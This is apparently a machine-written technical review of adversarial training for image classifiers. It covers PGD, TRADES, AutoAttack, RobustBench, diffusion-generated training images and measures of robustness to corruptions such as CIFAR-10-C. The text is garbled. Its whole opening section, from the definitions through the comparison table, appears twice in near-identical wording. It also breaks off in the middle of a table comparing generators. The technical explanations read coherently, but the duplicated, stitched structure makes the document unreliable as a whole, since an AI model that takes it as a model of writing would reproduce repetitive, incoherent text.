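# Diffusion-generated training data in adversarial training and its effect on corruption robustness

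## Adversarial training, image corruptions and three ways to measure the penalty

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to give the same answer when someone deliberately alters an image by amounts too small for a person to notice. During training, an attack algorithm searches for the small change to each image that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered image. The method works, but it needs a lot of data and makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. Since 2021, the best results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, have come from adding millions of artificial images made by diffusion models, a type of image generator.

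Cameras and weather also alter images, through blur, noise and fog, but nobody chooses these changes to cause errors. Diffusion-generated training images might reduce the penalty that adversarial training brings on corrupted images, or they might mostly improve accuracy under attack and on clean images. The answer depends a good deal on how the penalty is defined, so this section first explains the training method and the measures.

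### Training on worst-case images

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the task as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image drawn from the data D, y is its correct label and θ stands for the network's weights. The loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the worst loss that any allowed change δ can cause, and the outer minimum selects the weights that make this worst loss as low as possible. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change an attack may make. On CIFAR-10 researchers usually set it to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets an attack change every colour value at once, each by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to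 255.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds an approximate answer by repeating one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign and moves each value by α in that direction. The projection Π then brings any change that falls outside S, the set of allowed changes, back within it. With a step of 2 and a radius of 8, a value that starts at 100 and moves upward every time reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. After the attack, the network takes an ordinary training step on the altered image.

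Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets close to the true maximum by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much more damage. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary images, which is one reason so many papers on adversarial training use very large networks.

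A second loss that recurs in later work is TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. One is the share of images that the network gets wrong anyway. The other is the share that it gets right but that lie so near a decision boundary that a change within ε flips the answer. TRADES has a term for each:

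$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big\{ L(f(X), Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X' \in B(X,\varepsilon)} L(f(X), f(X')) \Big\}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image X with its label Y. The second term doesn't use the label. It compares the network's output on the clean image with its output on the worst image X′ inside the allowed ball B, and grows as the two outputs differ more. The factor 1/λ sets the balance between the terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Adversarial training is slow because an attack has to be run before every weight update. Zhang and colleagues say it typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

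Zhang and colleagues built a toy example in which a classifier must give up accuracy on clean data to gain robustness. Points lie on a line, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows every switch makes no mistakes on clean data, but an attack can flip all of its answers. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so its error under attack is lower. Photographs of cats and trucks are probably not packed together this closely, so the example shows that a trade-off can exist but not how large it is on real images. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compared robust models with plainly trained ones, found that the most recent robust models come closer to plain accuracy than early ones did, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

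### Measuring accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unmodified test set. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test images that an attack has altered within the perturbation radius. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest possible attack, since a better attack may find a harmful change that a weaker one missed.

Plain PGD misses quite a few. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size. The other is the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a network is extremely confident, so that PGD has no direction to follow and the network looks robust. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a row and needs no tuning by the user:

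- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are larger or smaller overall, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that queries the network up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 published classifiers. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than the original papers had reported.

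*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is the public leaderboard built on this test. It fixed the radius at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It excluded classifiers that answer at random, have zero gradients, or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because such designs often make attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Even with these exclusions, AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy. One model's reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack and to 7.4% under a simple extra attack with more restarts. Such cases seem to be rare, and AutoAttack now warns when it detects the pattern. Robust accuracy below means AutoAttack accuracy unless a sentence names another attack.

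### Diffusion models and FID

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical tutorial, describes two processes. A fixed forward process gradually adds random Gaussian noise to training images until almost nothing of the picture remains. A network then learns the reverse process, usually by predicting the noise in a noisy image. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. A class-conditional model also receives a label, such as "frog", and makes an image to match.

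The usual yardstick for the results is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They passed the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a network already trained to recognise objects, and recorded the activity of one late layer. For each collection they computed the mean and the covariance of that activity, m_w and C_w for the real images, m and C for the generated ones. The squared distance between the two is

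$$d^2 = \|m - m_w\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. The generators that Heusel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in 2017 scored between about 25 and 38. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) reported 3.17 with a diffusion model, and *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) reported 1.79 with a class-conditional one. However, FID describes whole collections of images and ignores their labels, so a generator could score well even if some of its images labeled as frogs look more like birds. This matters if a classifier is going to learn from them.

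### Corrupted test sets

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are test sets of damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made them by running ordinary test images through 15 algorithms, in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
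- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each algorithm has five severity levels, from barely visible to extreme, which gives 75 damaged versions of the test set. Some algorithms also vary between images at the same severity. For example, the fog pattern is different in each image.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the benchmark to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions that were not in its training data. They therefore asked researchers not to train on these 15 corruptions, though training with other distortions is allowed. They also supplied four other corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for use during development.

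Corruption accuracy is the mean accuracy over all 15 corruption types and 5 severities, whereas adversarial testing measures the worst case. Corruption tests involve no attack and use the same corrupted images for every classifier. An attack tailors its change to the particular classifier and stays within a tiny radius of the original image, while corruptions move an image much farther. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) pointed out that corrupted images lie so far from the originals, in the norms that adversarial training uses, that there is no obvious reason for the training to help. In the earlier results they reviewed, adversarially trained ImageNet models had shown no gain over standard ones on ImageNet-C, but the CIFAR-10 models of Mądry and colleagues had shown a gain on CIFAR-10-C.

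### Three meanings of the penalty

A claim that adversarial training carries a penalty under corruption can refer to at least three different measures, and the same model can score well on one and poorly on another.

The simplest measure is the corruption drop, which is clean accuracy minus corruption accuracy, in percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich used a related measure, "relative" corruption error, which divides the rise in error from clean to corrupted images by the corresponding rise for AlexNet, an early network.

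Another measure is how many points of corruption accuracy a user loses by choosing the adversarially trained model over the best models built to withstand corruption, such as the effects of bad weather and poor cameras. This measure does not depend on the model's starting point.

Both can be worked out from RobustBench's corruption leaderboard for CIFAR-10-C. It includes a plainly trained network, unlike the adversarial leaderboards, which *VanillaBench* criticises for having no plain baselines. The table compares that network with one trained adversarially at 8/255 without extra data, and one trained with AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered copies of each training image and trains the network to give consistent answers on them. The best corruption accuracy on the leaderboard is 92.78%, shared by two entries.

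| Training | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Corruption drop (points) | Points below the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 73.46 | 21.32 | 19.32 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29 | 76.37 | 8.92 | 16.41 |
| AugMix | ResNeXt-29 | 95.83 | 89.09 | 6.74 | 3.69 |

Accuracy drops by 8.9 points from clean to corrupted images for the adversarially trained network and by 21.3 for the plain one. Of that 12.4-point difference, 9.5 points come from the adversarially trained network doing worse on clean images, and only 2.9 come from it doing better on corrupted ones. A small drop is therefore not enough to show that a classifier is good, since one that gave every image the same label would have a drop of zero.

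Adversarial training looks poor when judged by distance, with the network 12.7 points behind AugMix on corrupted images and 10.5 points behind on clean ones. AugMix was never meant to stop an attack, so I would not read this as a failure of adversarial training at its intended task. But these results give no reason to choose the adversarially trained network if the only concern is corruptions such as fog.

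## Adversarial training, image corruptions and three ways to measure the penalty

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep its answer when someone deliberately alters the image by amounts too small for a person to notice. During training, an attack algorithm searches for the small change to each image that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered image. The method works, but it needs a lot of data, and classifiers trained this way make more mistakes on unaltered images. Since 2021, the method's best results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, have come from training on millions of additional images generated by diffusion models.

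Cameras and weather also alter images, but these corruptions aren't chosen to cause errors, as adversarial perturbations are. Diffusion-generated training images might reduce the penalty that adversarial training imposes on accuracy under corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, or they might mostly improve accuracy on adversarial and clean images. The answer depends heavily on how the penalty is defined, so this section first describes the training method and the measures.

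### Training on worst-case images

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the task as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image drawn from the data D, y is its correct label and θ denotes the network's weights. The loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause, and the outer minimum means that training adjusts the weights to make that loss as low as possible. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change an attack may make. On CIFAR-10 researchers usually set it to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255, may change at once by up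 to 8.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds an approximate answer by repeating one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction that increases the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign and moves each value by α in that direction. The projection Π then brings back any value whose change falls outside the allowed set S. With a step of 2 and a radius of 8, a value that starts at 100 and moves upward every time reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. After the attack, the network takes an ordinary training step on the altered image.

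Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets close to the true maximum by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much more damage. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary images, which is one reason very large networks are so common in this literature.

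A second loss that recurs in later work is TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. One is the share of images that the network gets wrong anyway. The other is the share that it gets right but that lie so near a decision boundary that a change within ε flips the answer. TRADES has a term for each:

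$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big\{ L(f(X), Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X' \in B(X,\varepsilon)} L(f(X), f(X')) \Big\}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image X with its label Y. The second ignores the label and compares the network's output on the clean image with its output on the worst image X′ inside the allowed ball B, growing as the two outputs differ more. The factor 1/λ sets the balance between the terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. They describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, because an attack must be run before every weight update.

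The same paper gives a toy case in which greater robustness requires lower accuracy on clean data. It considers points on a line whose correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows every switch makes no mistakes on clean data, but an attack can flip all of its answers. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it has the lower error under attack. Photographs of cats and trucks are probably not packed together this closely, so the example shows that a trade-off can exist but not how large it is on real images. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compared robust models with plainly trained ones, found that the accuracy gap is smaller for the most recent robust models than for early ones but still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

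### Measuring accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unmodified test set. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test images that an attack has altered within the perturbation radius. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a stronger attack may find a harmful change that a weaker one missed.

Plain PGD misses quite a few. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size. The other is the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a network is extremely confident, so that PGD has no direction to follow and the network looks robust. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a row and needs no tuning by the user:

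- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that stays the same when all the network's outputs grow or shrink together, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer;
- Square Attack, which queries the network up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images the classifier still gets right, and an image counts as correct only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 published classifiers. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than the original papers had reported.

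*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is the public leaderboard built on this test. It sets the ℓ∞ radius at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It excludes classifiers that answer partly at random, have zero gradients, or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these designs often make attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One model's reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack and to 7.4% under a simple extra attack with more restarts. It was the only entry at the time to trigger AutoAttack's built-in warning, so the problem seems uncommon. Robust accuracy below means AutoAttack accuracy unless the sentence names another attack.

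### Diffusion models and FID

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical tutorial, describes the method in two parts. A fixed forward process gradually adds Gaussian noise to training images until almost nothing of the picture remains. A network then learns to reverse this process, usually by predicting the noise in a noisy image. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of it. A class-conditional model also takes a label, such as "frog", and makes an image to match.

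The usual yardstick for the results is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They passed the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a network already trained to recognise objects, and recorded the activity of one late layer. For each collection they computed the mean and the covariance of that activity (m_w and C_w for the real images, m and C for the generated ones). The squared distance between the two is

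$$d^2 = \|m - m_w\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. The generators that Heusel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in 2017 scored between about 25 and 38. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) reported 3.17 for a diffusion model, and *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) reported 1.79 for a class-conditional one. But FID describes whole collections of images without taking labels into account, so a generator could score well while some of its "frogs" look more like birds, which matters if a classifier is going to learn from them.

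### Corrupted test sets

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are test sets of damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made them by running ordinary test images through 15 algorithms, in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
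- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each algorithm has five severity levels, from barely visible to severe damage, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Some algorithms vary from image to image even at a fixed severity. For example, each image gets a different fog pattern.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well a classifier handles unfamiliar corruptions, so they discouraged training on these 15 and supplied four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for use during development.

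Corruption accuracy is the mean accuracy over all 15 corruption types and 5 severities, with no attack, whereas robust accuracy measures the worst case. Every classifier is tested on the same corrupted images, while an attack tailors its change to the particular classifier and stays within a tiny radius. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, pointed out that corruptions move images so far that it is unclear why adversarial training should help at all. In the earlier results they reviewed, adversarially trained ImageNet models had shown no gain over standard ones on ImageNet-C, but the CIFAR-10 models of Mądry and colleagues had shown a gain on CIFAR-10-C.

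### Three meanings of the penalty

The claim that adversarial training carries a penalty under corruption can mean at least three things, and the same model can look good on one measure and poor on another.

The simplest measure is the corruption drop, which is clean accuracy minus corruption accuracy, in percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich used a related measure, which divides each network's rise in error on corrupted images by that of AlexNet, an early network. By that measure, ResNet-50 was slightly less robust than AlexNet (105 against 100), although it classified both clean and corrupted images much more accurately.

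Another measure is how many points of corruption accuracy a user gives up by choosing the adversarially trained model over the best models built to withstand corruption, such as that caused by bad weather or poor cameras. The model's starting point does not affect this measure.

RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C leaderboard has the numbers for both. It includes a network with standard training, and *VanillaBench* points out that the adversarial leaderboards lack one. The table compares that network with two others. One was trained adversarially at 8/255 without photographs from outside the training set (entries that use such extra data do better). The other was trained with AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training image and trains the network to answer consistently on them. Two entries share the leaderboard's best corruption accuracy, 92.78%.

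| Training | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Corruption drop (points) | Points below the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 73.46 | 21.32 | 19.32 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29 | 76.37 | 8.92 | 16.41 |
| AugMix | ResNeXt-29 | 95.83 | 89.09 | 6.74 | 3.69 |

The drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images is 8.9 points for the adversarially trained network and 21.3 points for the plain one. Of the 12.4-point difference, 9.5 points come from the adversarially trained network doing worse on clean images, and only 2.9 come from it doing better on corrupted ones. A small drop therefore doesn't imply high accuracy on corrupted images, since a classifier that gave every image the same label would have a drop of zero.

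Adversarial training looks poor when measured by its distance from AugMix. The adversarially trained network is 12.7 points behind AugMix on corrupted images and 10.5 points behind on clean ones. Adversarial training is meant to defend against attacks, which AugMix does not do, but these results give no reason to choose the adversarially trained network if the only concern is corruption such as fog.

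The three networks also have different architectures, which probably matters most for the 2.9-point gain. The adversarially trained network has 70 layers to the plain one's 28, and its layers are wider. When Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 both ways, adversarial training at 8/255 scored 73.8% on CIFAR-10-C against 74.5% for plain training, although adversarial training at a much smaller radius beat both. So adversarial training beats plain training on corrupted images in these leaderboard entries, but that is doubtful as a general rule at 8/255. Architecture is less of a concern for the gap to AugMix, because that gap is wide and the AugMix network is not the largest of the three.

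Both measures also fail to separate robustness from clean accuracy. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared a model that falls from 80% to 75% on a changed test set with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate after the change, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. The researchers fitted a trend to many standard models to predict accuracy on the changed test set from clean accuracy, then counted only the accuracy a model achieves above that trend.

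Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, carried the idea over to adversarially trained models, and theirs is the third meaning of the penalty:

$$R'(f) = R_{ood}(f) - \beta(R_{id}(f))$$

R_id is the accuracy of model f on the original test set, and R_ood is its accuracy on shifted images. The linear function β, fitted over a large group of models, predicts R_ood from R_id. They call R_ood minus this prediction effective robustness. When R is accuracy without any attack, effective accuracy is a clearer name, and effective adversarial robustness can then mean the same residual with robust accuracy used for both R_id and R_ood.

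R_ood differs from corruption accuracy. Li and colleagues defined shifted accuracy as the equally weighted average of corruption accuracy and mean accuracy on four natural shifts. These shifts are test sets of real images from other sources (CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10-R). Shifted accuracy and corruption accuracy can differ greatly. CARD-Deck, an ensemble of pruned networks and one of the two entries at the top of the RobustBench corruption leaderboard, has a corruption accuracy of 92.8% and a shifted accuracy of 83.5%.

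For example, Li and colleagues list a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training that has a clean accuracy of 83.4% and a shifted accuracy of 64.6%. The line predicts a shifted accuracy of 65.7% for a model with that clean accuracy, so the ResNet-18's effective accuracy is −1.1 points. CARD-Deck's effective accuracy is +5.4 points, and its robust accuracy is about 1% under MM5, an attack that is faster than AutoAttack and gives similar results.

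The meaning of effective accuracy depends on which models the line was fitted to. Taori and colleagues used models with no special robustness training, so zero meant "no better than a standard model". Li and colleagues used 706 robust models, some of them trained with generated images. A typical adversarially trained model therefore scores near zero largely because of how the line was fitted, and effective accuracy cannot measure the penalty of adversarial training relative to standard training. It can still show whether an ingredient such as generated images lifts a model above the common trend. The line fits most shifts closely but fits noise, fog and contrast less well, so the measure is less reliable for those corruptions.

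A high effective accuracy doesn't make a model a good choice either. One network in the same comparison, trained against attacks limited by a model of human perception, scores +2.3, well above the PGD-trained ResNet-18. But its shifted accuracy is 57.1%, 7.5 points lower than the ResNet-18's. The +2.3 means only that it does well for a model with a clean accuracy of 71.6%.

The published figures imply that the line has a slope of about 0.94. Suppose a new source of training data raises a model's clean accuracy by 5 points and its shifted accuracy by 4.7. The model classifies foggy images more accurately, and its distance to the best corruption-trained models shrinks. The difference between clean and shifted accuracy grows by 0.3 points, while effective accuracy stays the same.

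## How generated images are made and used in adversarial training

Adversarial training needs more images than CIFAR-10 has. In 2020, the best network against attacks at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 57.14% when trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The same design reached 65.87% when also trained on photographs from a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) asked whether a generator trained only on the original 50,000 images could close this gap. The owners of the larger collection had withdrawn it over offensive images, which was another reason to look for a substitute.

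Using generated images in adversarial training looked unpromising because a generator trained on CIFAR-10 learns only from images the classifier already has. The common view was that generated images lack the variety needed to train better classifiers.

### The procedure

The teams whose work follows all used roughly these steps.

1. Train a generator on the original training set and nothing else. In practice researchers often download a finished CIFAR-10 model. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, checked with the makers of two such models that no outside images had gone into them.
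2. Sample a large set of images, usually a million or more, and store them before training starts.
3. Give each image a label. Images from a class-conditional generator already have one. If the generator is unconditional, an ordinary classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images supplies the labels. The one that Gowal and colleagues used had a test accuracy of 95.68%.
4. Filter the set, if desired, by the classifier's confidence. A common choice is to sample five million images and keep the 100,000 that score highest in each of the ten classes.
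5. Fill each training batch with original and generated images in a fixed proportion. At a mixing ratio of 0.3, three images in ten are original.
6. Attack every image in the batch, including the generated ones, usually with ten steps of PGD against the current weights.
7. Update the weights on the result, usually with the TRADES loss.
8. Fold the new weights θ into a running average, θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ, and go back to step 5. With τ = 0.995, a typical value, the average reaches back over roughly the last 200 updates. The final classifier uses θ′.

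Most teams also hold back 1,024 training images, attack them regularly during training with a 40-step PGD, and keep the weights that do best.

Steps 5 to 7 amount to minimising a weighted sum of two adversarial losses. Written for plain adversarial training rather than TRADES, it is

$$\min_\theta \; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat y)\in \hat D}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, \hat y)\Big]$$

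Here D is the original training set, D̂ is the generated set with labels ŷ, and γ is the mixing ratio. Setting γ to 1 gives the method of Mądry and colleagues.

In most of these papers, an epoch is 50,000 images regardless of the size of the generated set, so adding generated images changes how often each image is used but not the length of an epoch. In a run of 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images and a mixing ratio of 0.2, each original image is used about 400 times and each generated image fewer than two times on average.

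### The first experiments

In March 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind posted a paper on how to prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. The usual remedy was to stop training early. Averaging the model's weights over the course of training also helps, but the team suspected that it helps most when accuracy holds steady, because otherwise the average includes weights that are getting worse.

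They therefore looked for training data that would prevent the fall. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image onto another, prevented it, as did a million images from DDPM, the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues. Images from two other types of generator did not prevent it.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for two sizes of WideResNet, 28-10 (36 million weights) and 70-16 (267 million). The DeepMind team added the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack, but this changes their CIFAR-10 figures by less than 0.2 points.

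| Training data | 28-10: clean (%) | 28-10: robust (%) | 70-16: clean (%) | 70-16: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 84.32 | 54.44 | 86.02 | 57.17 |
| With CutMix | 86.22 | 57.50 | 87.25 | 60.07 |
| With 1 million DDPM images | 85.97 | 60.73 | 86.94 | 63.58 |
| With DDPM images and CutMix | 87.33 | 60.73 | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| With 500,000 extra photographs | 89.42 | 63.05 | 90.51 | 65.88 |

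Without CutMix, the generated images raised robust accuracy about three quarters as much as the extra photographs did. They raised clean accuracy only about a third as much on the smaller network and a fifth as much on the larger one, so in this first version they mainly improved robust accuracy. CutMix closed some of the gap in clean accuracy, but on the smaller network it didn't improve robust accuracy beyond what the DDPM images had already achieved.

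Gowal and colleagues, largely the same team, extended that paper's work on generated data. Their longest run used 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs. The larger WideResNet reached 66.10% robust accuracy (66.11% under AutoAttack alone) and 88.74% clean accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained the same way reached 58.50% robust accuracy, more than the far larger WideResNet-70-16 had reached without generated images.

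On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a million DDPM images raised the larger network's robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) from 30.03% to 33.49% but lowered its clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary images) from 60.86% to 60.46%.

A separate group reached similar results at almost the same time. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, added ten million DDPM images, labelled by a classifier with 99.0% test accuracy. Compared with TRADES networks of the same design, robust accuracy rose from 53.1% to 60.6% on a WideResNet-34-10 and from 48.7% to 55.7% on a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy rose by 2.1 and 2.6 points, respectively.

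Their version differs slightly from the steps above. Each batch is half original and half generated, but the loss gives the original half a weight of 0.4 and the generated half 0.6. Training takes twice as long as the baseline, regardless of how many images the generator has made. Sampling a million images, with 250 denoising steps each, took almost 24 hours on a cluster of graphics cards.

### Diffusion models against other generators

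Diffusion models are one of several ways to generate images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network, the discriminator, to tell generated images from real ones, and another, the generator, to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. A variational autoencoder learns to compress images into short codes and to turn random codes into images.

Gowal and colleagues compared DDPM with two GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, and with VDVAE, a variational autoencoder. They drew a million images from each, trained a WideResNet-28-10, and tried a wide range of mixing ratios for every generator. The table shows the best robust accuracy for each.

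| Generator | Type | FID of the images | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44 |
| VDVAE | Variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 13.78 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 2.57 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.15 | 60.73 |

Images from all four models helped, but DDPM images helped most, even though StyleGAN2 has the better FID. For clean accuracy, StyleGAN2 images helped more, adding up to 3.45 points compared with up to 2.05 for DDPM images.

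To find out why, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each generator and used Inception features to find the most similar image to each one among 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and the other generated images. For an ideal generator, a third of the matches would fall in each group. For BigGAN, 70% of the matches were other BigGAN images, which suggests that its images are either too alike or too far from real ones. The figure was 45% for StyleGAN2 and 42% for DDPM, so this test explains BigGAN's weakness better than it explains the 2.6-point gap between StyleGAN2 and DDPM.

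The contrast is sharper when training uses no original images. A network trained on a million DDPM images had a robust accuracy of 58.43% on the real test set, about four points higher than a network trained on the 50,000 real images. A network trained on BigGAN images had a robust accuracy of 43.34%. It had about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images, so it had learned its training data well, but those images were a poor substitute for real photographs.

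The best mixing ratio, meaning the share of original images in each batch, depends on the generator. The DeepMind team normally used 0.3 with DDPM images, but the best value was 0.8 for blurry random images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to each class. More original images make a batch more realistic but leave less room for new content, so it makes sense to use a smaller share of images from a poor generator.

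Sehwag and colleagues compared seven generators. For each one, they trained a ResNet-18 only on a million generated images and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images.

| Source of training images | Source of labels | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | Original | – | – | 48.7 |
| DDPM | Classifier | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1 |
| StyleGAN | Generator | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0 |
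| WGAN-ALP | Classifier | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5 |
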